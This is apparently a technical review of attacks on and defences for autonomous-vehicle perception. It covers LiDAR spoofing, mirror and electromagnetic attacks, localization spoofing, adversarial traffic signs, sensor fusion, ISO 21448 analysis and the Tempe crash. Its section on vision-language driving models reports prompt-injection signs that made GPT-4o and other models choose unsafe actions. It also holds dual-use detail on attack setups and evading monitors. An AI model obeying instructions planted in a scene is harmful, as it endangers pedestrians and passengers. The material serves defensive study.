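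In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues from the same two universities presented a follow-up, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, at the NDSS security conference. They found no earlier published attack that had hit a target moving at more than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away. The team built a roadside device that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits and follows it as the car approaches. The device could aim at a car 110 metres away travelling at 60 km/h.

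They also improved the removal attack to get past fingerprinting. Some false pairs of pulses match the expected gap by chance, and sending more pulses produces more matches. The team concentrated the pulses on the part of the scan that contained the object, and removed at least 96% of the points there in stationary tests on two fingerprinting sensors. In an outdoor test with both cars parked, Apollo's detector missed a car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

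For the fast tests, a human drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a straight, flat private road. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane, and the team made four runs at each of six speeds. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128 (fingerprinting), no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
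|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The result for the Livox sensor is convincing. Between 20 and 40 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and almost never with it. Braking at 6 m/s² from 60 km/h takes 23 metres, plus nearly 17 metres for each second the car takes to respond, so a late detection in this range would cause a crash. But the sample is small. The car crosses a 10-metre band in 0.6 seconds, so four runs at ten scans a second would give about 24 scans per band. A 96% miss rate would mean that the detector found the pedestrian in just one of them.

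The results were different for the fingerprinting sensor. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it made no measurable difference, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack. A reader who saw only "50% success" for that range would wrongly attribute those misses to the attack. In the last 10 metres the detector did better under attack, which shows how noisy these figures are. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at close range mainly to their device sometimes failing to pick up the LiDAR's light. They suggest ways to fix this, so the problem may not limit future attacks.

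Driving software controlled the vehicle only in a separate, much slower experiment. The team installed Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a small development vehicle with an older LiDAR. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. During the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. At 15 km/h, an injected wall made it stop and kept it stopped for as long as the attack continued. Both attacks succeeded at the vehicle level, which earlier LiDAR work had not achieved on a real vehicle running a full driving system.

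A crash at 60 km/h is therefore an inference from two experiments, one run at that speed and the other with driving software. Sato and colleagues consider such a crash very likely to be feasible, which seems reasonable for a vehicle that detects obstacles with LiDAR alone, as theirs did. They give no success rate for a robotaxi with several LiDARs, cameras and radar, and they acknowledge that companies may have their own protections. Before publication, they warned five LiDAR suppliers and eight driving companies. According to their conference slides, one carmaker asked for more time to investigate. The slides also list costs of $2,300 for the device and about $10,000 for laboratory instruments, and note that building the device takes considerable engineering work.

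### Deceiving LiDAR without a laser

Mirrors can also hide real objects from a LiDAR or create phantom ones. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors costing about $60 in total. A mirror in front of a traffic cone can deflect the LiDAR's pulses so that no echo returns and the sensor doesn't detect the cone. At another angle, the pulses bounce off the mirror to some other object and return the same way. The sensor calculates positions as if the pulses had travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror. If the mirror is 8 metres from the sensor and the object is 5 metres from the mirror, a phantom appears 13 metres from the sensor, the sum of the two distances.

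The team tested the mirrors outdoors with a modern LiDAR on a vehicle running Autoware, and the phantoms could trigger emergency braking. Fingerprinting should not help much against mirrors, because the LiDAR itself emitted every pulse that returns. Shop windows, wet roads and polished cars reflect pulses in the same way, so an assessor should also treat mirror effects as a functional insufficiency.

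PhantomLiDAR, which researchers at Zhejiang University published in 2025, targets a LiDAR's electronics instead of its optics. Circuits inside the sensor can act as small antennas, and the team used electromagnetic interference to add, remove and scramble points in its output and to switch it off. They tested five commercial LiDARs and ran some feasibility tests with movement. The attack matters because it bypasses the checks that a LiDAR applies to incoming light. Its main weakness is probably short range, as with most attacks that use radiated interference.

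### Shifting the car's own position

LiDAR localization software relies on scan matching, which finds the shift and rotation T that best fits the latest points pᵢ to a map or to earlier scans. The best fit minimises the sum of the squared distances e(Tpᵢ) between each point and its match. How firmly the points fix the position depends on the matrix H = ΣJᵢᵀJᵢ, where Jᵢ describes how point i's distance changes as T changes. If H has a very small eigenvalue, the fit barely changes when the car's estimated position moves in the corresponding direction. Between two long, smooth walls, for example, scan matching fixes the sideways position well and the forward position poorly.

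SLAMSpoof attacks simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) in places where only a few lidar points fix the car's position in one direction. If those points all lie on one side of the car, perhaps on a single kiosk, one roadside laser can falsify them. Nagata and colleagues devised a score that finds these places along a route. In simulation, the removal attack caused an average error of 14.1 metres when their method chose the laser's location, compared with 1.1 metres for random locations. An operator could use the same score to find the weak spots on its own routes.

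The team then drove a LiDAR-equipped ground vehicle past a real laser and tested three localization programs. Removing points caused position errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres, and injecting points caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres. The abstract's figure of more than 4.2 metres for all three programs therefore fits only the removal attack. Any of these errors would be dangerous, since 0.29 metres is enough to bring a car to the lane line on a local road. However, they are errors in the programs' estimated position, and the test did not measure how far a self-driving vehicle left its lane.

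The attack also depends on the generous assumptions that the vehicle locates itself by LiDAR alone, with no satellite or inertial data, and follows a fixed route that the attacker knows. The researchers also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres to vary the difficulty along the course. An autonomous shuttle bus on a fixed route comes closer to these conditions than a robotaxi does.

In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) dropped some of these assumptions. Two of their three target programs also used an inertial sensor, and the surroundings were full of buildings and other features that normally make scan matching reliable. Their false wall moves steadily towards or away from the car. Each step is small enough for the software to accept the wrong match, and the errors add up. They simulated lasers at 100 places along each of three recorded routes and counted an attack as successful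 if it caused an error of at least 3 metres. The moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the older method, which used a stationary wall.

The physical test of the attack reached nearly 100% success, but it used a sensor rig indoors, and the "100 trials" were repeated runs of the software on the same recorded data with different random seeds. The result shows that the programs fail reliably on those recordings, not that an attacker would succeed every time. The attacker must still know the route and the LiDAR's scan pattern, and according to the paper, sensors with random timing or fingerprinting may resist the attack. The paper also proposes a defence that compares the LiDAR position with inertial data.

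### Signs that give orders

Some end-to-end driving models include a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. Such a model can read a sign that no engineer anticipated, but it may also obey a sign placed by an attacker. An ordinary patch attack makes the network misinterpret the camera image, whereas here the model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's command is inside the material that the model was supposed to analyse.

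*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. The method searches for wording and colours that work across many images of a scene. It assumes the attacker can query the model and knows the instructions its developers gave it, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

For the driving test, the researchers used DriveLM, a system in which the model answers a series of questions about camera images before choosing an action such as braking or turning. They added signs digitally to still photographs of real streets. On images the method had not used in its search, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% without a sign. InternVL chose it 51.3% of the time, but also 33.1% of the time without a sign, so the attack had much less effect on InternVL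 than the 51.3% figure suggests.

The team also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car while another robot blocked its path. The correct command was to stop.

| Model | Wrong command without a sign | With a sign on the other robot | With a sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

These rates are based on the model's responses to photographs from the robot's camera, taken in different positions and lighting. In one case, GPT-4o's response contained both a warning that moving forward could cause a collision and a recommendation to do so anyway, because the sign indicated that it was safe. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor safeguard unless a person or system acts on its warnings. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so passers-by might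 not understand the instructions on them.

In the clearest test of a whole control loop, a simulated drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. It always chose the safe roof until the researchers put a sign on the dangerous one, after which it landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. The researchers did not attack a full-size car or a commercial driving system. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the attack's success rates against it are a poor guide to how a current model would respond. Better text recognition alone may not protect newer models, though. The researchers think it made GPT-4o more vulnerable than InternVL on new images.

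*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks that altered the text instructions given to driving models, imitating lost data, passengers' remarks and deliberate tampering, and found the models highly vulnerable. An operator can protect those instructions with ordinary computer security. But an attacker who puts a sign in the street needs no access to the car, and the operator cannot stop the car from seeing the sign. Telling the model to ignore all writing would make it worse at driving, because road crews put up temporary signs and flaggers hold boards with instructions, and a car that ignored them could drive into a closed lane. The model has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the scene, for instance whether a "proceed" sign can be right while people are still on the crossing.

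## From a fooled component to the vehicle's behaviour, and which defences help

A car has several seconds to recognise a stop sign as it approaches, so a sticker that fools the camera's neural network in most frames may still fail to hide the sign. Few studies test how such an attack affects the vehicle's behaviour. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for attacks on neural networks that made a whole vehicle violate its functional or safety requirements. They began with 9,748 search results, kept 1,125 after filtering by publication venue, and ended with 21 papers. This shows how small the evidence base is, although 21 in 1,125 is not the share of attacks that work on a vehicle, because keyword searches also turn up irrelevant papers. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in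 *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that researchers thoroughly test whether an attack achieves its immediate goal, but rarely test whether the vehicle then does anything dangerous.

### Traffic-sign attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the best test of this gap in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They tried published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The cars have driver assistance and show recognised signs to the driver. By agreement with the manufacturers, the paper does not reveal which result belongs to which car.

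The team used three published methods for hiding a sign with printed stickers, including one by Eykholt's group. They used each method on two publicly available networks, which gave six patterns for each type of sign, and tested the patterns on cars whose software they could not inspect. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations. The researchers drove each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

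The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked in all three runs of the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car. One of them used a method that had fooled unfamiliar networks only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, while the method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Published success rates were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on a real product. The low overall rate also understates the risk to owners of the one vulnerable model.

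The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted frames in which an academic network missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted drives. With only three runs, a pattern that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, since a pattern with that rate would fail all three runs about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05). The low speed probably also helped the cars recognise the sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so its camera had far more chances to detect the sign.

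### Why a single detection can be enough

To find out why, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars had stored the sign and its position, and still responded as if it were there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds of it leaving view. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, a design the researchers call spatial memorization.

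Suppose the car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, because one detection puts the sign in memory. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once:

P(hide) = pⁿ, P(fake) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, hiding works 35% of the time and faking almost 100%. This assumes that the chances are independent, but successive camera frames are similar, so a pattern that fools the network from 20 metres will probably fool it from 19. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. The true rate therefore lies between 35% and 90% for hiding, and between 90% and almost 100% for faking.

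The researchers turned this reasoning into two metrics that can be calculated from tests on an ordinary network. They divide the distance d over which the network normally detects the sign into n bands and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, it has d/vt chances to do so, and the metrics are

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/nvt) for hiding, and SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt) for faking.

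The table gives their results for hiding a stop sign, averaged over several speeds and storage times. The "known network" is the one the researchers used to design the pattern, and the last two columns are averages over six other networks.

| Method | Frames fooled, known network | SysHA, known network | Frames fooled, other networks | SysHA, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (Eykholt and colleagues) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
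| SIB (Zhao and colleagues) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE (Jia and colleagues) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Fake signs show the opposite pattern. The SIB method's fake stop sign fooled the known network in only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack did, but the fake sign's estimated success rate was 87.6%, almost twice that of the hiding attack.

The metrics are a clear improvement on counting frames, but their exact values should be read with caution. Oddly, two of the methods score better on unfamiliar networks than on the one they were designed for, because one weak distance band can make the whole product small. RP₂, for example, succeeded in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The storage time t matters even more, and outsiders know only that it is at most a second in the cars that store signs. For an attack that works 90% of the time throughout a 30-metre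 approach at 30 mph, SysHA is 79% if the car needs a second to store the sign and less than 1% if it needs a twentieth of a second.

Sign memory also cannot fully explain the results on the real cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the academic ones probably mattered too.

For a robotaxi, a detailed map can do the same job as sign memory. If the map contains a permanent stop sign, a sticker over the real one may have no effect. A false sign is harder for the vehicle to reject, because road crews put up real signs that are not on the map.

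### Tracing an error to the brakes

The three-run tests show whether an attack worked on a given car but not where it failed. Zhang and colleagues provide a way to trace this, which they call a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are attacks, errors in the vehicle's components, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes carries the conditions under which one leads to the next. Four conditions decide most cases:

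- Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error.
- Continuity is how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame.
- Distance is how close the false or missing object is to the vehicle.
- Under sensor fusion, the corrupted data must outweigh what the other sensors report.

In one attack, a laser adds a false lead vehicle to the LiDAR data. In the simplest version, the false vehicle appears a few metres ahead and the planner brakes hard. Forging a car within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR remains difficult because a real car at that distance returns a dense, detailed set of points.

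In a more feasible version, the phantom appears farther away, say 30 metres ahead in the next lane, and drifts towards the robotaxi's lane at 1 m/s. After a few frames, the tracker confirms it as a moving car. The prediction software extends the movement three seconds ahead, which puts the phantom 3 metres to the side, in the robotaxi's lane. The planner then brakes, even though the phantom never appeared close by. For this to work, the attacker must keep the phantom moving consistently over many frames, and the system must rely on the LiDAR over a camera that shows an empty lane.

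Simulations of highway driving support the emphasis on continuity. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, found that even brief phantom objects could cause unsafe braking and delay the response to real hazards. A phantom's consistency over time affected the controllers more than errors in its position alone.

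Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had evaluated only 4 under sensor fusion. Nobody has shown whether the other 55 would work against a vehicle that combines its sensors, so a risk assessment that treats them as proven threats to a robotaxi goes beyond the evidence.

Small details of real driving software also affect whether an attack works. Baidu's Apollo includes a neural network known to be vulnerable, but it uses that network to predict another vehicle's movements only when the vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise its predictions depend mainly on lane information. Apollo also makes no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack placed objects around a parked car to make the prediction software expect the car to pull out, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo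 would never have made that prediction.

The quality of each graph depends on the judgement of two experts, who drew it separately and then settled their differences. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they can show whether a route is blocked or open but not how often a vehicle would crash. In a pilot study, 15 security researchers mostly rated the graphs as accurate, but only 53% approved of the treatment of uncertainty in them.

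### When later modules make things worse

The tracking that keeps following a pedestrian when detection misses a frame can also turn an intermittently detected phantom object into a continuous track, and prediction can then wrongly forecast a collision with it. An assessor therefore cannot assume that every module after the cameras and LiDAR weakens an attack.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated three such failures on recorded drives, using research software for detection, tracking and prediction. In one, they switched the label on a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the "car" and the "motorcycle" as different objects, dropped the car's history and started a new track. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the system had no forecast for a car that was clearly visible.

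In the second demonstration, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the combined camera and LiDAR system failed to detect a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third, they shifted the robotaxi's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. Every other vehicle then appeared in the wrong place, and the software wrongly predicted that one of them would accelerate towards the robotaxi.

None of these errors required erasing a car from the sensor data. But the researchers inserted them directly into the software, so a physical attacker would still have to produce them at the right moment. The demonstrations also stopped at the prediction stage, before any vehicle had to brake or steer.

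### Sensor hardware

The earliest place to stop a false signal is the sensor itself. LiDAR pulse fingerprinting, one such defence, blocked one removal attack almost completely, but within a year Sato and colleagues had a version of the attack that got past it.

Manufacturers cannot simply make the fingerprint longer. Sato and colleagues point out that doubling the number of pulses would double the laser's average power, which could harm people's eyes. Using more of the limited power for authentication would also shorten the sensor's range.

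Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose a second check that needs no extra pulses. Their LiDAR chip is designed to vary both the gap between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. It accepts an echo only if

|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε,

where Δt and r are the gap and ratio it sent, Δt̂ and r̂ are those it received, and τ and ε are the tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path, so distance weakens them equally and leaves the ratio unchanged.

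An invented example shows how much it helps to check both the gap and the ratio. Suppose one in five false pairs matches the gap by chance, and one in ten matches the ratio. With five false pairs per measurement, at least one passes 67% of the time if the sensor checks only the gap, but about 10% of the time if it checks both. With fifty false pairs, at least one passes both checks 64% of the time.

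In the team's experiment, the double check preserved 73% of the measurements of a pedestrian 40 metres away during an attack, compared with none without it. The result is promising but preliminary. The team tested indoors and applied the strength check afterwards to recorded data. More importantly, they used the older removal attack, not the improved one that had defeated fingerprinting. They also acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a further defence.

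Another approach tries to recover the real echoes after the attack. A LiDAR normally records how the returning light varies over time, picks out the strongest peak and discards the rest. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that uses the full recording. Modern LiDARs measure several directions at once with separate receivers. An outside laser produces the same pattern in all of them, whereas real echoes differ because they come from different objects. The network was trained to find and remove the shared pattern. It recovered 92% of the vehicles hidden by an attack in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests.

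They trained the network on attacks with slightly randomised timing, to prepare it for attackers less predictable than today's. This is sensible, but the randomisation is the defenders' guess about how an attacker would adapt. The method also needs data that most commercial LiDARs do not provide, so an operator could not add it with an ordinary software update. The same laboratory at Keio University contributed to both defences and to the attacks they address. Its members know the weaknesses well, but tests by an independent team would be more convincing.

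### Sensor fusion

Combining sensors makes many attacks harder, but how much it helps depends on how the system handles disagreement between them. Suppose an attack fools the camera 80% of the time and a separate attack fools the LiDAR 50% of the time, independently. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding a pedestrian requires fooling both, which works 40% of the time, but creating a phantom obstacle requires fooling only one, which works 90% of the time. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors agree, the two figures swap. Real systems weigh confidence scores and earlier frames instead of using these simple rules, but they still have to trade missed objects against false ones.

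In 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues found that existing LiDAR spoofing attacks did not disrupt systems that combined LiDAR with cameras, then designed one that did. A camera gives an object's direction much better than its distance, so a box around a car in the image could match an object anywhere in a cone extending behind the car. The attackers placed false LiDAR points inside that cone. The camera and LiDAR data then appeared consistent with a car at the wrong distance. All eight perception systems they tested were vulnerable, including five that combined the two sensors.

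An attacker can also fool both the camera and the LiDAR with one object. In 2021 Cao and colleagues designed oddly shaped road objects that neither sensor's software recognised. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in their tests, and in simulation a vehicle running industry-grade driving software hit the object every time. Khan and colleagues instead simulated an infrared laser aimed at the camera together with LiDAR spoofing, which produced a phantom that defences for individual sensors did not catch. The FusionRipper attack showed that localization has the same weakness.

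Fusion should still count as a defence in a risk assessment, because it forces an attacker to coordinate attacks on several sensors or know how the system combines them. But an assessor should count it only after testing the system against attacks designed to defeat fusion, since attacks that ignore fusion are easier to block.

### More robust models

Developers can also make the neural networks themselves harder to fool. The usual method, adversarial training, searches for the change δ that causes the network's worst error on each training example x, and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that error:

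min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct answer and L measures the error. Curran and colleagues say that this substantially strengthens a network against known attacks but may slightly worsen its ordinary performance. A small loss still matters for a fleet that meets far more ordinary pedestrians than adversarial patches.

In 2022 a team led by Yulong Cao trained prediction software on manipulated vehicle movements. The software then performed 46% better under attack but 3% worse on ordinary data.

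Defences have a much worse record against adaptive attackers. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen published neural-network defences they examined, most of them for image recognition, even though the designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. None of the thirteen was a complete driving system, and an attacker placing a patch on a real street faces constraints that one altering a digital image does not. Still, when developers report that their network resists their own attacks, an assessor should ask who else has tried to break it.

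### Consistency checks

A forged object often breaks a physical rule. LiDAR pulses cannot pass through a solid car, for example, so few points should appear inside it or directly behind it. In 2020 Sun and colleagues used this rule to reject phantom cars, cutting the average success rate of their own spoofing attack from about 80% to 5.5%. Two years later, Hallyburton's group reported that placing false points behind a real car got past existing defences against LiDAR spoofing, because the points look consistent with the scene.

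Similar checks look for the empty "shadow" that remains when an attack erases an object from the LiDAR data. Curran and colleagues note that an attacker could try to fill in the shadow with false points. This complicates the attack, which must then remove some points and add others in the right places.

Checks can also compare sensors that an attacker cannot easily reach at the same time. Nagata and colleagues, whose moving false wall misled LiDAR localization, built a defence that compares the LiDAR's estimate of the vehicle's movement with that of the inertial sensors. It adds the disagreement in direction to the disagreement in speed, with a weight for each:

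D = w₁E_direction + w₂E_speed.

If D exceeds a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR position, navigates by inertial sensors and restarts LiDAR localization once the attack ends. It detected position errors caused by spoofing, including those from the team's own new attack, with more than 90% accuracy. Unlike the waveform method, it uses only sensors that most autonomous vehicles already have.

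This backup is accurate for only a limited time. With the acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² used earlier, inertial navigation alone drifts by 0.29 metres in about 3.4 seconds, enough to reach the lane line on a local road. Wheel sensors can extend that time considerably, but the vehicle should still use it to slow down and stop safely. An attacker might also move the false wall slowly enough to keep D below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attacks but cause more false alarms on bumpy roads.

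### Checks on the planner

If a false object gets through all of this, a separate monitor can still check the planned path or the vehicle's response before the error causes harm. It might reject a sudden swerve, or compare the vehicle's movement with the movement its steering and brakes should have produced. Zhang and colleagues consider such checks widely applicable but most effective against large or persistent deviations.

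Work on drones and small ground robots shows how attackers can exploit that limit. In 2018, Choi and colleagues found that a monitor of this kind could detect attacks that made a robot move in ways its controls did not explain. In 2019, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman kept their false sensor readings just below the alarm thresholds of similar monitors, and the small errors accumulated and pushed the vehicles off course. Few comparable tests on full-size driverless cars have been published.

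A check on the planner also needs its own source of information. If it uses the same object list as the planner, it will approve a path through a pedestrian whom the perception software has missed. An independent radar that can trigger the brakes avoids this problem, although it can be fooled separately and may brake for objects that aren't there.

Some attacks cause no unsafe action for the monitor to reject. In 2022, Wan and colleagues reported nine flaws in open-source planning software that let harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes beside the road, make a vehicle stop or give up a manoeuvre. A stationary vehicle satisfies most safety rules. To catch this, the monitor would also have to check whether there was a good reason to stop, which is much harder to specify than a minimum distance.

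### Agreement between vehicles

Other vehicles can provide a view that a roadside attacker has not corrupted. If three cars report an empty lane and one reports a lorry in it, the lorry report is suspect. Zhang and colleagues note that this defence depends on good communication and on which vehicles the system trusts.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled one vehicle in a shared perception system could add or remove objects in another vehicle's view, with a success rate above 86% in simulation. Honest vehicles detected 91.5% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3%, by comparing which areas they could see were free or occupied.

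That 3% could be a serious problem in ordinary traffic. Suppose it applied to every exchange between vehicles and one exchange in a thousand was malicious. Out of 100,000 exchanges, the system would catch about 92 attacks and raise nearly 3,000 false alarms. A vehicle could respond to each alarm by just ignoring the shared data and relying on its own sensors, but it would then often lose the benefit of sharing.

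An adaptive attacker would avoid contradiction by placing the false object where no honest vehicle can see, or by controlling enough vehicles to outvote the others. The first is often possible, because shared perception is most useful for blind spots.

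## Finding perception failures that need no attacker

Most of the time nobody is trying to fool a self-driving car, but it still meets low sun, fog and objects missing from its training data. An assessor can look for attacks by working out what an attacker would want, but finding failures that no attacker causes requires a systematic search, which ISO 21448 provides.

### The ISO 21448 procedure

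Suppose a robotaxi picks up passengers in private car parks, and some owners close theirs at night by hanging a chain between two posts.

The engineers first describe the function, in which the car turns off the street into car parks at up to 30 km/h, day or night, and stops for anything solid in its way. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) notes that the standard covers gaps in the specification as well as poor performance. If the specification lists people, vehicles and walls as obstacles but leaves out chains, the software can fully meet the specification and still drive the car through a chain.

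The engineers then look for functional insufficiencies and for the road situations that make them dangerous, called triggering conditions. If the LiDAR's scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them at 30 metres is about 10 cm, and infinitely thin beams would hit a level chain 2 cm thick in only about one scan in five. At 6 metres the gap is 2 cm and a beam nearly always hits. A car doing 30 km/h that takes a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop, and at that distance the beams hit the chain in about two scans out of five. A sagging chain crosses more scan lines, but the software may still discard a few isolated points as noise. The triggering condition is therefore a taut chain, probably at dusk, when the cameras are little help.

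The engineers next reduce the known danger. They could add chains to the training data, fit a better sensor, keep the car out of private car parks or halve its speed. At 15 km/h the car stops within 5.6 metres, where the LiDAR detects the chain reliably. After any change they test again, because a fix can cause new errors elsewhere. Retraining is particularly awkward because, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, fine-tuning a network changes its weights, which makes earlier validation obsolete.

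The standard divides the situations a car could meet in its operational design domain into four areas, according to whether the engineers know about them and whether the car behaves safely in them. Chains were in the unknown and dangerous area before anyone thought of them. The analysis moves them to the known and dangerous area, and the lower speed then moves them to the known and safe one. The aim is to shrink both dangerous areas, but engineers can only work directly on the known one.

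For the unknown side they need an estimate. One option is the Good–Turing formula, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find:

P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If test drives produced 400 perception failures, and 12 kinds of failure occurred only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 3%. The answer depends on how finely the engineers divide failures into kinds, and it holds only for roads like the ones they drove. It also gives no indication of how dangerous the new kind would be. Still, it is better than the common practice of stopping when the team runs out of ideas.

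### What perception failures look like in the logs

A log records what the software computed, which may differ from what was on the road. Engineers therefore reconstruct the scene, often with larger and slower networks that can use later frames to correct errors in earlier ones. If the car detected a pedestrian at 15 metres and had a clear view at 30, the pedestrian was presumably already there at 30.

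| Failure | Typical sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Missed object | The object first appears at close range despite a clear view earlier, or the car hits something absent from its object list |
| Wrong or unstable class | The label changes from frame to frame while the position changes smoothly |
| Wrong distance or speed | The box jumps towards or away from the car, or the speed does not match successive positions |
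| Lost track | One object gets a new identity number and its speed history starts again |
| Object outside the trained classes | LiDAR points with no box around them, or low scores spread over several classes |
| Glare, fog, rain or night | Many objects appear later than usual at the same time; saturated pixels in glare, stray LiDAR points close to the car in fog |
| False confidence | High scores on detections that later frames contradict |

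False confidence is the hardest of these to notice, because the software that should raise a warning has none to raise. Engineers measure it by sorting detections into bands by score and comparing each band's average score c with the share a that proved correct:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) |a_b − c_b|,

where n_b is the number of detections in band b and N is the total. If the software gave 1,000 detections a score of about 0.95 and only 880 were right, that band is overconfident by 7 percentage points. A good average can hide a bad result at night, so the calculation needs repeating for each condition. And it has a blind spot: a pedestrian whom the network missed altogether has no score, so the miss never enters the sum.

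### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 that evening, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a prototype with a safety driver at the wheel, not a driverless taxi or a car with the driver assistance that carmakers sell. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, published a detailed timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip.

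| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
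| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Safety driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

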